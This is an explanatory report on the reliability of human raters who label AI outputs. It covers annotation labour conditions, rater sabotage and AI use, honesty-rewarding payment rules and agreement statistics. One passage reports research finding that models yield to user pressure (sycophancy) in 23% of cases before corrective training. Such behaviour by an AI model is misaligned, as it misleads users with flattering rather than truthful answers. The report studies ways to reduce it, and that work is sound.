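In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) studied how annotation companies handle doubtful labels. They spent several weeks observing work at one company each in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and did 24 interviews, some with managers elsewhere and with engineers who use such data. The workers labelled images rather than chatbot responses.

A reviewer in Buenos Aires said that annotators brought questions to her, she asked the team leader, the leader asked quality assurance, and the client had the final say. She had once been entirely sure of her reading of the instructions, but when the client rejected it, she concluded that she had been wrong. On another project, a client let the team invent its own categories for vehicles at a petrol station. A quality analyst said the team still tried to guess what the client would value most.

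Few workers described this as pressure. In Sofia, annotators sorted photographs of faces into seven ethnic groups, including "Chinese", "Indian" and "Latino". The annotator who managed the project thought it was easy, partly because nobody had asked him questions about it. The others may have agreed with the categories, or they may have seen no point in asking. Workers found clear instructions helpful when deadlines were short. The study is therefore better evidence that workers adopt a client's view than that they hide their own. It may also overstate how strong hierarchies are across the industry, because Miceli and colleagues chose companies with traditional management structures.

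A client who needs labels for a particular product can reasonably define the categories. But if a developer collects preference labels to learn what people prefer, raters who try to guess the developer's taste tell it only what it already thinks.

At GlobalLogic, raters discussed disputed items in consensus meetings. The Guardian's ten interviews include a claim that the more domineering rater prevailed. This fits the experiments on confident colleagues, but so few interviews can't show how often it happened. A company could test the claim with its own records. If one rater wins 90% of disagreements but was originally right on only 60% of the disputed gold items, that rater is probably winning through persistence more than accuracy.

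### Jobs and complaints at GlobalLogic

Raters may also judge the risk of disagreeing by what happens to colleagues who complain about other things. *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) describes a case that the Alphabet Workers Union filed with the US labour board. The union alleged that GlobalLogic banned talk of wages in its online forums and fired Ricardo Levario, a task lead, for raising the subject. It said his dismissal had made his colleagues less willing to exercise their rights. In a recording that the union shared, a manager encouraged workers to share memes but not content that "feels negative" to others.

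Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic later fired another rater, Michael Bailey, after he shared a recording of his disciplinary meeting in a private union chat. The company also told content moderators not to ask each other too many questions. This restriction could affect ratings directly. Moderators who cannot ask about a doubt will not find out that someone else shares it, so they lose the support that a single ally gave Asch's participants.

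GlobalLogic had about 1,800 raters working on Google's AI products in early 2025 and about 1,400 by May. AFP reports that the company dismissed almost 250 people in September, after several had complained about pay differences. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, citing a Wired report, puts the number at more than 200 over two months. The timing alone does not show that the complaints caused the dismissals. None of these articles describes GlobalLogic punishing anyone for an unpopular rating.

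Google said that Hitachi, GlobalLogic's parent company, employs the workers and is responsible for their working conditions. It also said that it audits suppliers against its code of conduct. GlobalLogic declined to comment for Fraizer's article.

No published survey or platform data appears to show how common such experiences are among people who rate model outputs. Most available accounts come from people who chose to speak to a reporter or a union, and people with complaints are more likely to do so. Researchers could survey raters about how often in the past month they submitted an answer they thought was wrong, and why. Platforms could check whether raters disagree less often in the weeks after a rejection.

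### AI use and sabotage

Some raters avoid making the judgment at all. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents. All three said reviewers may not use AI for the work, and two said people had lost their jobs for using it. One had the impression that "tons" had been caught among thousands of contractors. Another admitted using AI as "a little boost" and said the work had brought no joy.

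Contractors who have a chatbot do their rating may make the feedback less independent as well as less honest. If ten of them put the same comparison into the same chatbot, the developer may pay for ten human judgments and get ten copies of the chatbot's. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told 404 Media that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one.

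Enforcing the ban on AI use can make ordinary disagreement riskier. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. The internal guidance tells them to judge the overall pattern and not to use AI detectors, which it calls unreliable. They are also told not to explain to raters why they suspect AI, since that would help people hide it. Withholding the reasons is a sensible precaution against cheating, but an innocent rater cannot answer an accusation without knowing its basis.

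Suppose 50 out of 1,000 contractors use AI. If reviewers catch 80% of them and wrongly suspect 5% of the others, they will suspect 40 people who used AI and about 48 who didn't. More than half of the suspects are innocent, so a company needs further evidence before it dismisses anyone.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst response on purpose and sometimes chose at random. The contractor said they felt guilty about this kind of work and doubted that the sabotage made much difference, since there were hundreds of other raters. If 99 raters pick the better response 70% of the time and one always picks the worse one, the share of correct labels falls from 70% to 69.3%, and the reward model's score gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.81. The damage is greater on items with only one label, or if many raters do the same. Gold items make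 it easy to catch a rater who always picks the worst response, but not one who does so only occasionally.

### Paying for honest answers

Under some payment rules, an honest minority answer can earn more than a false majority one. Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues proposed in 2005, treats each answer as a forecast of what a peer will say. Suppose one rater in seven calls a certain kind of response unsafe. A randomly chosen peer says "unsafe" 40% of the time when the first rater does, but only 10% of the time when the first rater says "safe". The programme uses these percentages as the first rater's forecast that the peer will say "unsafe", and scores the forecast against the peer's answer using the Brier score.

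A rater who thinks the response is unsafe expects a 40% chance that the peer will agree. Saying "unsafe" gives an average penalty of 0.24, compared with 0.33 for saying "safe", so the rater does better by answering honestly even when expecting to be in the minority.

However, raters can do better by coordinating. If everyone always says "safe", the penalty is 0.01, compared with an average of 0.11 when everyone is honest. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment in which workers on Mechanical Turk played a simple version of the game repeatedly. They quickly settled on false reports that paid more, and were less truthful than workers who received a fixed fee. The experiment's design favoured the fixed fee, since telling the truth took no effort and the workers had many rounds to learn to coordinate.

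Peer prediction also requires the programme to know the 40% and 10% figures in advance. The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004, gets around this by asking raters for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, set out the formula. If $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of raters who gave answer $k$, and $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of their predictions of that share, everyone who gave answer $k$ receives the information score

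$$I_k = \ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}$$

If 30% of raters say "unsafe" but everyone predicted 20%, each "unsafe" answer scores ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The other 70% said "safe" against a prediction of 80%, so they each score ln 0.875, or about −0.13. The minority answer scores higher because it is more common than raters predicted. A second score rewards accurate predictions, which gives raters a reason to predict carefully. In this example, it lowers everyone's total by about 0.03. When the two scores have equal weight, all the raters' totals add up to zero, so a programme that pays by score also needs a base payment.

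The rule depends on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A rater who finds a response unsafe should expect "unsafe" to be a more common answer than the average rater predicts, and so should expect to score well by giving it honestly. The theory also assumes that raters start with the same expectations and draw the same conclusions from the same opinion, but Lehmann notes that starting expectations often differ widely. Honest answers maximise a rater's expected score only if the other raters are honest too, and raters can coordinate on false answers under this rule as well.

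The original method also needs a large group, but few preference comparisons receive dozens of labels. With three raters, the share who say "unsafe" can only be zero, one-third, two-thirds or one. Researchers have designed versions for small groups, but these tend to be more complicated. None of the versions fixes an honest mistake, because the nine raters who think "complete" means "long" would be reporting their real opinion.

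How a programme turns scores into money can also affect whether raters have reason to be honest. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, note that real payment schemes are often non-linear, for example when only the highest scorers get a bonus. They found that no existing peer-prediction rule guaranteed honesty across a wide range of such schemes without strong assumptions, and they propose one that does for questions with two answers. *Effort-aware Fairness* used a simplified truth serum and paid a $5 "Honesty bonus" to the top 10% of scorers. The bonus may have encouraged people to think carefully, but the original proof for the truth serum does not automatically cover a contest for a bonus.

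Much of the experimental support for these rules comes from telling people that honesty will maximise their reward, without explaining the formula. In a 2013 study by Weaver and Prelec, people who made real donations gave 44% of their earnings. People asked only how much they would give said 77% on average without this message and 47% with it. Barrage and Lee (2010) found a weaker effect: 81% voted for a hypothetical donation, 66% did so after the honesty message, and 40% voted for a real one. Lehmann argues that such studies test the message rather than the formula, and that the message may be untrue if other people answer dishonestly. Weaver and Prelec also ran an experiment without the message, in which people saw their scores after each question and gradually claimed to recognise fewer made-up names. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend these rules for practical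 use.

Nobody appears to have reported paying human raters by either rule for preference labels that trained a language model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses the idea, and *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that standard RLHF methods assume truthful feedback, even though raters may misreport to influence the model. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proves that a suitable system of charges can make honesty the best choice. It suggests that companies such as OpenAI might charge raters, but low-paid workers would have good reason to refuse.

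Researchers have applied the rules to models instead. Mytsyk and colleagues used the truth serum to score groups of answers from the same model. After training on these scores, the model changed its answer under pressure from a user 4% of the time, down from 23%. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to score a model's answer by how well it helps a second model predict a third model's answer. Neither result shows how paid raters would respond to such a rule.

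### Could shared strain shift ratings?

Pressure may also change what raters sincerely prefer. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that sustained stress or distressing material could push many raters in the same direction. They expect strained raters to favour responses that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation. This hypothesis is untested. Most of the evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, and they acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot responses.

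In one illustration, 20% of labels come from strained raters, and strain makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose a validating response. The overall preference for that response rises by three percentage points, for example from 50% to 53%, which adds 0.12 to the reward model's score gap. Adding more raters under the same conditions would not remove the shift. Nobody has measured the share of labels that come from strained raters or the effect of strain on their choices, so the result shows only that a modest shift could remain after averaging across raters.

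Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions:

- The longer raters have worked with distressing content, the more they prefer unconditional validation.
- Trained models show the validating style most strongly when users write about trauma or loneliness, and least in neutral requests for information.
- Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on trauma-related prompts.
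- Affected models spend more of a response on validation before they suggest practical steps or outside help.
- When a prompt is on the border between refusal and emotional support, as when a user mentions suicidal thoughts, affected models lean towards support.

The last four concern model outputs, whose warmer style a company might have chosen deliberately. The first is the most direct test, but it requires rater records that only companies hold. Even with those records, raters who see more distressing content may also receive different comparisons. A company could randomly assign some raters to a break and others to ordinary moderation work, then give both groups the same comparisons, some neutral and some about personal distress. If the groups answered alike, that would count against the hypothesis. Tired raters might also prefer shorter responses, which would shift their ratings together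 in a different direction.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot study with 200 prompts and three versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open model. It would test whether their measures of emotional style are reliable, but not whether strained raters caused the style.

### Protecting dissent

The best-supported protection, based on the conformity experiments, is to have raters record a private answer before they see a colleague's or reviewer's. The developer should keep that first answer even if the rater later changes it. Otherwise, the developer cannot tell whether two people agreed from the start or one deferred to the other.

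It also makes sense to pay for the time a task reasonably takes and not to dock pay for a minority answer. Gold items can catch careless work. A programme that wants to pay for accuracy can thoroughly verify a random sample of items and pay bonuses only on those. Lehmann explains that a scoring rule which rewards honesty still does so when the programme checks only some answers. For a rater who cares only about average earnings, a possible $10 bonus on 5% of items is worth as much as a possible 50 cents on every item. Raters must not know in advance which items the programme will verify, and the reviewers need to be right.

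Raters should be paid for the time they spend contesting a rejection, and the reviewer should not know which answer is the rater's and which is the supervisor's. No published experiment appears to have tested this arrangement with people who rate model outputs. The case for it rests on the cost of unpaid appeals and the evidence that people defer to others. A programme can test it by tracking how often appeals succeed and whether raters disagree less after losing one.

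Miceli and colleagues recommend recording who resolved each disagreement and whose categories the labels follow. A developer can use this record to check whether one person decided a large share of the labels, though it does not make a supervisor less intimidating. They base the recommendation on their fieldwork and did not test whether keeping such records improves the data.

There is even less evidence on how secure contracts, breaks and psychological support affect ratings, although there are good reasons to provide them anyway. AFP reports that a Kenyan data labellers' association wants a code of conduct that covers all three, along with fair pay and the right to organise. OpenAI told AFP that it takes appropriate action when suppliers breach its contract terms. A developer could use its contract terms to bar suppliers from punishing raters for minority answers. A supplier could introduce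 this rule one team at a time and compare, before and after, how often raters disagree and how often they are right on gold items.

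## Measuring how reliable the raters are

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It is useful for comparing results from one week to the next on the same task. But raters also agree by chance, and how often depends on how common each label is. If two raters each mark a random 90% of responses as safe without reading them, they will agree on about 82%.

### Agreement beyond chance

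The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to correct for this. Let $p_o$ be the observed agreement, and let $p_e$ be the agreement two raters would reach if each used every label as often as before but on random items. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance. The table shows two batches of 100 responses, and the raters agree on 90 in each.

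| Batch | Both say "safe" | Both say "unsafe" | Raters disagree | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels equally common | 45 | 45 | 10 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 90% of labels are "safe" | 85 | 5 | 10 | 82% | 0.44 |

In the second batch, chance alone accounts for 82 points of agreement, and the raters achieved 8 of the remaining 18. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, describe kappa's dependence on label frequency as one of the strongest criticisms of it. The lower kappa is still useful to the developer, because each rater called 10 responses unsafe and the other agreed about only 5 of them. If the aim is to find unsafe responses, the 90% agreement is more misleading than kappa. Reporting the counts alongside kappa lets readers judge for themselves.

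Kappa is simpler to calculate for preference labels. If the software randomises which response appears on the left, each rater will pick the left one about half the time, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then twice the proportion of agreement, minus one. The 73% agreement among Stiennon's researchers would then give a kappa of about 0.46.

### Matching the coefficient to the data

Cohen's kappa compares two raters who labelled the same items, and it estimates chance agreement from each rater's own label frequencies. Fleiss' kappa is for items that all have the same number of labels, possibly from different people, and it estimates chance agreement from everyone's pooled label frequencies. The two often give similar results. If one rater calls 20% of responses unsafe and the other 40%, chance agreement is 56% by Cohen's method and 58% by Fleiss'.

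Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement $D_e$ expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, which suits a programme where each rater sees only some of the items. It also lets the researcher decide how much each disagreement counts. For unordered categories, every disagreement counts the same. For numeric scores, researchers usually use the squared difference, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. Weighted kappa also lets the researcher weight disagreements, but it is for two raters.

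The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for numeric scores. It estimates how much of the variance in the scores comes from differences between the items:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The middle term in the denominator is the variance in rater severity. Because this version includes that term, it measures absolute agreement, and a strict rater lowers it. Another version leaves the term out and measures consistency. If the three variances are 1, 0.25 and 0.75, absolute agreement is 0.50 and consistency is 0.57. Absolute agreement is the right choice when different raters score different responses, because their severity then affects which response looks better. Consistency is enough if the same raters score everything and only the ranking matters.

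| Measure | Data | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Categories | Two, or the average over pairs |
| Cohen's kappa | Categories | The same two throughout |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered categories | The same two throughout |
| Fleiss' kappa | Categories | A fixed number per item, who may change |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories, ranks or scores | Any number, with gaps allowed |
| ICC | Numeric scores | Two or more |

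### Why the verbal thresholds are conventions

Many papers describe a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate" and one of 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial". These names come from a 1977 article by Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who called the divisions arbitrary. Journals have often expected a kappa of at least 0.6. The first batch in the table meets that threshold and the second does not, although the raters disagreed the same number of times in both.

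The second figure is also very imprecise. With 100 items, its standard error is about 0.15, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.16 ("slight") to 0.73 ("substantial"). The standard error for the first batch is about 0.06.

Ordinary preference data would usually fall short of a kappa of 0.6, which takes 80% agreement on preference labels. If two raters' errors are unrelated, each must be right about 89% of the time to agree that often. Wong and colleagues report typical values of 0.3 to 0.5 for user preference and satisfaction ratings, and 0.2 to 0.4 for judging whether online discussions are toxic. They argue that the fixed scale suited two graduate students with detailed guidelines and balanced data, but is too strict for a diverse crowd doing a subjective task. They also think its strictness has led researchers to stop reporting reliability. ImageNet and SQuAD, two of the most cited datasets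 in machine learning, were published without reliability figures.

A developer who enforces a minimum reliability coefficient gives the team a reason to remove difficult items, which raises the coefficient without improving anyone's judgment. It makes more sense to compare the coefficient with what well-trained raters achieve on the same items, and to consider how the developer will use the ratings.

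### One rater or the mean of several

A developer who averages several ratings needs to know how reliable the average is. Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published the formula in 1910. If a single rater's reliability is $\rho$, the reliability of the mean of $k$ raters is

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

An ICC of 0.27 for one rater gives 0.81/1.54, or about 0.53, for the mean of three. The mean of nine would reach 0.77, and it would take 11 raters to reach 0.80. The same ratings can therefore look poor or respectable depending on whether a paper reports the ICC for one rater or for the mean of several, and papers do not always specify which.

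The single-rater figure is relevant when each label enters training separately, as preference labels usually do, and the averaged figure is relevant when the developer compares models by their mean scores. The formula assumes that additional raters are as good as the current ones and make unrelated errors.

### Strict, cautious and impressionable raters

A single reliability coefficient doesn't show why raters disagree. One rater may be stricter than the rest (severity), another may avoid the ends of the scale (central tendency), and a third may let one overall impression decide every separate score (the halo effect). The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre published in 1989, helps tell these effects apart.

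Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use it to study ratings of hate speech. Applied to chatbot responses, it gives the odds that rater $j$ scores response $n$ at $k$ rather than $k-1$ on criterion $i$:

$$\ln\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the quality of the response, $\delta_i$ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, $\alpha_j$ is the rater's severity and $\tau_k$ is the threshold for moving up to score $k$. All four are on the same log-odds scale.

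Suppose two raters, with severities of 0 and 1, use a five-point scale with thresholds of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Both score a response with a quality of 1 on a criterion with a difficulty of 0. For each pair of adjacent scores, the first rater's odds of choosing the higher one are 2.7 times the second's. Over many such responses, the first rater's scores average about 3.9 and the second's 3.0.

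If the first rater had scored only chatbot X and the second only chatbot Y, two equally good chatbots would appear almost a full point apart. The model can correct this if the raters also scored some of the same responses, because the gap between their scores on those responses reflects the difference in severity. Without any overlap or shared gold items, nobody can tell whether low scores come from a strict rater or a bad chatbot. Even a good estimate of severity shows only that one rater is stricter than the other, not which of them applies the standard correctly.

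The basic model gives all raters the same thresholds, so it cannot show central tendency. An analyst can find it by estimating separate thresholds for each rater. For a response with a quality of 2, a rater of average severity with the thresholds above would give a 5 about 57% of the time. If the outer thresholds were −3 and 3, the rater would give a 5 only 23% of the time. As a quick check without special software, an analyst can compare how widely raters' scores vary on the same items. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes extensions for response styles such as central tendency, for shifts in severity over time and for raters who are less consistent than others. These extensions need more ratings per rater, so they suit a stable workforce better than a crowd whose members each do a few tasks.

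To detect halo effects, an analyst subtracts the model's predicted scores from the actual ones and checks whether a rater's differences on separate criteria rise and fall together. If a rater scores a fluent answer one point above the prediction for accuracy, completeness and relevance alike, the fluency has probably influenced all three. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) applied this method to AI models that score essays and found that the result depended on the comparison group. The planned comparison, which used different scoring forms for the AI and human raters, suggested that the AI judges had at least as much halo as trained humans. A check on matching forms found no credible excess of halo in the AI judges.

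If every rater lets fluency raise every score, however, the statistical model will overestimate the quality of fluent responses. The residuals will then shrink, and the analysis won't detect the halo effect. It also won't detect severity if all the raters are too strict.

The thresholds can also reveal a faulty scale. Each threshold should be higher than the last, because it should take more to move a rater from "agree" to "strongly agree" than from "neutral" to "agree". Sachdeva and Boudol used a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions. Its creators had reduced the question about genocide from five answers to two because people's thresholds were out of order. When Sachdeva and Boudol had nine AI models rate 5,990 of the comments, the models' thresholds on the five-point violence question were also out of order. Alpha for that question was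 still 0.758, so raters can agree well on a scale whose middle points mean little.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) also checked that its human and AI raters used all five scores when rating summaries. If almost nobody gives a 2, there is too little data to estimate the thresholds on either side of it.

### A severity offset and a vanishing alpha

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) reports the rater-level figures that most papers leave out. The researchers sent 15 chatbots the same 30 messages, one a day, from a simulated user who gradually becomes psychotic. Four trained psychology students independently rated all 449 responses. The main scale, recognition stage, runs from 1 (the chatbot takes the user's claims at face value) to 4 (it consistently treats them as signs of a mental health problem).

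Alpha on this scale was 0.761. The ICC was 0.820 for a single rater and 0.948 for the mean of four, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. On the psychoeducation scale, the ICC was 0.280 for a single rater and 0.609 for the mean of four. The researchers judged that scale too unreliable to analyse fully, although 0.609 would count as "substantial" on some readings of the usual labels. Their final scores were medians, while the averaged ICC describes means, so it only approximates the reliability of those scores.

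One rater's recognition scores averaged 2.47, and the other three averaged between 2.09 and 2.21. All four rated the same responses, so the gap cannot come from differences in what they were given to rate. Weighted kappa was 0.91 to 0.95 among those three but 0.68 to 0.70 between each of them and the first rater. Taking the median of the four scores removed most of the effect, because scores of 3, 2, 2 and 2 have a median of 2. The median would not have helped if only one rater had scored each response.

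The first rater also gave the highest scores for emotional support, at 2.09 compared with 1.49 to 1.62 for the others. But a different rater gave the highest scores for psychological interpretation, at 2.25 compared with 1.73 to 1.80. A Rasch model with one severity per rater would average over such differences. Adding a term for each combination of rater and criterion would capture them, so a trainer would know which definition to go over with which rater.

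Sterna and colleagues calculated alpha separately for each chatbot and got values from 0.84 to slightly below zero. Alpha was lowest for four chatbots that never left stage 1, even though the raters agreed most on these chatbots. Suppose two raters score 30 such responses. One gives every response a 1, and the other gives 29 ones and a single 2. They agree on 97% of responses, but alpha is exactly 0 because pairing the 60 scores at random would produce the same amount of disagreement. If each rater gives one 2, on different responses, alpha falls to −0.02.

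A low alpha can also mean that raters really do disagree. When raters had to flag responses that told the user to stop using the chatbot and get professional help, alpha was 0.17. One rater flagged 38% of responses and another 6%, so they understood the definition differently. The quickest way to tell real disagreement from a lack of variation in the items is to compare how often each rater uses each label. If everyone gives nearly everything the same score, the items do not vary enough to test the raters, and the programme needs a more varied sample.

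### How many raters per item

With a budget of 1,000 ratings, a developer can have one person rate each of 1,000 items, or ten people rate each of 100. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google Research, simulated such choices to find how many ratings it takes to show reliably that one model matches human judgments better than another.

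The simulator estimates from a real dataset how much people tend to disagree. For each simulated item, it draws a set of answer probabilities, such as 70% "toxic" and 30% "not toxic". Human raters and model A both draw their answers from these probabilities. Model B's probabilities are partly random noise, so model A is better by design. The simulator repeats this 1,000 times and compares the results with a version in which the two models are equally good. The simulations covered budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 raters per item.

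The researchers used four datasets. The first has 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people rated for toxicity. DICES has 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety. D3code has 4,554 items that 4,309 people from 21 countries rated for offensiveness. The last has 2,000 tweets about jobs, with five raters per tweet, and they used two of its questions separately.

The table shows the smallest budget that gave a statistically significant result when noise made up 30% of model B's probabilities, and the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget. Accuracy measures how often a model matches the most common human answer. Total variation measures how far the model's distribution of answers is from the human distribution. The most common answer is the same whether six or nine out of ten people call a comment toxic, so only total variation reflects that difference.

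| Dataset | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Jobs, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Jobs, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) summarises the result for practitioners. The usual one to five raters per item are often too few, more than ten are often necessary, and about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough. Korn and Welty add that if the aim is only to match the majority, more items help more than extra raters. In the table, one or two raters per item were best for accuracy in four of the five cases, which supports this.

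The right-hand columns would be risky to copy literally because they cover so few items. A budget of 500 ratings with 80 raters per item covers about six conversations, and 250 ratings with 240 raters per item covers a single tweet. Such small samples work in the simulator because model B is equally noisy on every item. A real model may do well on most prompts and badly on medical ones, and six conversations could easily include no medical prompts. The researchers say they did not explore other kinds of noise or test their advice on newly collected data. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), an earlier simulation study with seven datasets, also found that as many as 100 ratings per item could be worthwhile at a fixed budget.

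*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion. At the same budget, studies with one rating per item ranked systems more consistently than studies with two ratings on half as many items. However, its data had only three ratings per item, so it could not test ten or more.

Some of the conflict comes from what each study measures. If a developer wants a model's mean score from $N$ items with $K$ raters each, and raters' errors are independent, the variance of the mean is

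$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}{NK}$$

The budget fixes $NK$, so the second term stays the same however the developer divides the ratings, and the first term is smallest with one rater per item. If both variances are 1, the standard error is 0.045 with 1,000 items and one rater each, and 0.105 with 100 items and ten raters each. But the developer needs more than one rater per item to learn how people's judgments of the same item differ.

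The formula also leaves out differences in severity between raters. If only five people produce the 1,000 single ratings, and their severities have a variance of 0.1, the standard error rises from 0.045 to 0.148. With 50 people, it rises to 0.063. The total number of raters can therefore matter more than the number per item, although severity mostly cancels out if the same people score both models in a comparison.

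*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, supports this. The researchers resampled real ratings and kept track of who gave each one, because one strict rater affects many items. For accuracy on DICES with 5,000 ratings, the p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.045, so the evidence was weaker than it had seemed. In the toxicity data, where the same people had rated batches of 20 comments, accuracy needed 2,500 ratings instead of 500. The best design for accuracy on DICES had 40 raters per conversation, whereas the first study had favoured one, so the advice for accuracy is less settled than the first study suggests. Programmes should at least store a permanent identifier for each rater, because this analysis is impossible without one.

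All these studies are about evaluating models. For training a reward model, which learns from many comparisons at once, one label per comparison may work well. But a programme that never has two people rate the same item can't measure agreement. Sending a random 10–20% of items to several raters, as Stiennon's team did, leaves most of the budget for new items.

### Comparing separate pools

Agreement within one team may not extend beyond it. To measure this, Wong and colleagues analysed four million judgments of facial expressions in videos, which separate pools of raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur had made using the same template. Their coefficient, cross-kappa, is also one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but it compares only pairs of ratings that come from different pools:

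$$\kappa_x(X,Y) = 1 - \frac{d_o(X,Y)}{d_e(X,Y)}$$

For sadness, kappa was 0.51 in Mexico City and 0.52 in Budapest, and cross-kappa between the two cities was 0.47, so raters agreed with those in the other city almost as well as with those in their own. For contentment, kappa was 0.45 in Mexico City and 0.64 in Kuala Lumpur, and cross-kappa was −0.03. Raters within each city applied a fairly consistent standard, but agreement between the two cities was no better than chance. Raters in Mexico City and Budapest agreed somewhat about contentment, with a cross-kappa of 0.27, so Kuala Lumpur was the exception.

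A low cross-kappa can also come from noise within the pools. Wong and colleagues correct for this by dividing it by the geometric mean of the two internal kappas:

$$\text{normalised } \kappa_x = \frac{\kappa_x(X,Y)}{\sqrt{\kappa_X\,\kappa_Y}}$$

For awe, the cross-kappa between Mexico City and Budapest was 0.08, but both internal kappas were about 0.12, so the normalised cross-kappa is 0.69. Raters in the two pools had broadly similar standards, but neither pool applied them consistently. They need clearer examples for awe, whereas for contentment someone has to decide which standard the programme should use.

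Few developers will repeat the ratings for a whole dataset in three cities. Wong and colleagues suggest having trusted raters, such as specialists or the researchers themselves, re-rate a random subset, with at least two ratings per item. A subset of 200 items would need at least 400 extra ratings. If crowd raters agree with each other much more than the trusted raters do, they may be colluding or following guidelines that oversimplify the task. Lower agreement among crowd raters may come from unclear guidelines or unequal skills, or just from the group being more diverse.

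Unusually high agreement among raters should be checked, as the results for the label "contemplation" show. Kappa was 0.75 in Kuala Lumpur, 0.05 in Mexico City and 0.12 in Budapest, so only the Kuala Lumpur data would count as good by the usual thresholds. However, Kuala Lumpur's cross-kappa with each of the other pools was only about 0.04. Its raters may have shared a sharper idea of contemplation, or a shortcut that nobody else used, and these coefficients are not enough to tell which.

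### Testing whether agreement is inflated

Every coefficient in this section rises when raters make the same mistakes. In the earlier example of three raters, one of whom starts copying another, the mean kappa would rise from 0.16 to 0.44 while the majority became less accurate. For the ICC, suppose the true quality of responses and each rater's personal error both have a variance of 1, and an error that all raters share has a variance of 0.25 across items. The ICC for the mean of nine raters is then 0.92, but true quality accounts for only 73% of the variance in that mean, because the ICC counts the shared error as a real difference between items. With more raters, the ICC approaches 1, but the share of variance due to quality never exceeds 80%.

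One test compares ratings made before and after raters talk to each other. Raters first answer alone, then discuss a randomly chosen half of the items. Suppose they agree on 85% of the items they discussed and 73% of the rest. With 200 items in each half, that difference is about three standard errors. Gold answers on the same items show whether the raters became more accurate or began to share more mistakes. If their errors are unrelated, a rise in accuracy from 84% to 92% would explain the whole increase in agreement. If accuracy stayed at 84%, the raters are now making the same mistakes more often.

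Raters may also have indirect contact, through a shared aid. In *UniSumEval* (2024), a benchmark for summaries, raters without special training who had help from an AI model reached an agreement of 0.65 on summaries of meetings, compared with 0.40 for linguistic experts on an earlier benchmark. The researchers note that their raters did not accept the model's labels indiscriminately. Because the two benchmarks differ in other ways, it is unclear from the gap whether the aid improved people's judgment or only made their answers more alike.

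A second test compares pools of raters that have had no contact and have different trainers and chat rooms. If agreement is 85% within each pool and 65% between them, at least one pool has developed its own standard. Equal figures suggest that copying and local habits are not the problem, but the guidelines could still be at fault, since both pools may have learned the same error from them. At least one pool should therefore work from separately written instructions or consist of people who know what the developer intended. If such a group repeated the work of the nine raters who take "complete" to mean "long", each group could agree perfectly among its own members, but the two groups would disagree on every pair where the shorter answer is better.

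## Settling disagreement between raters

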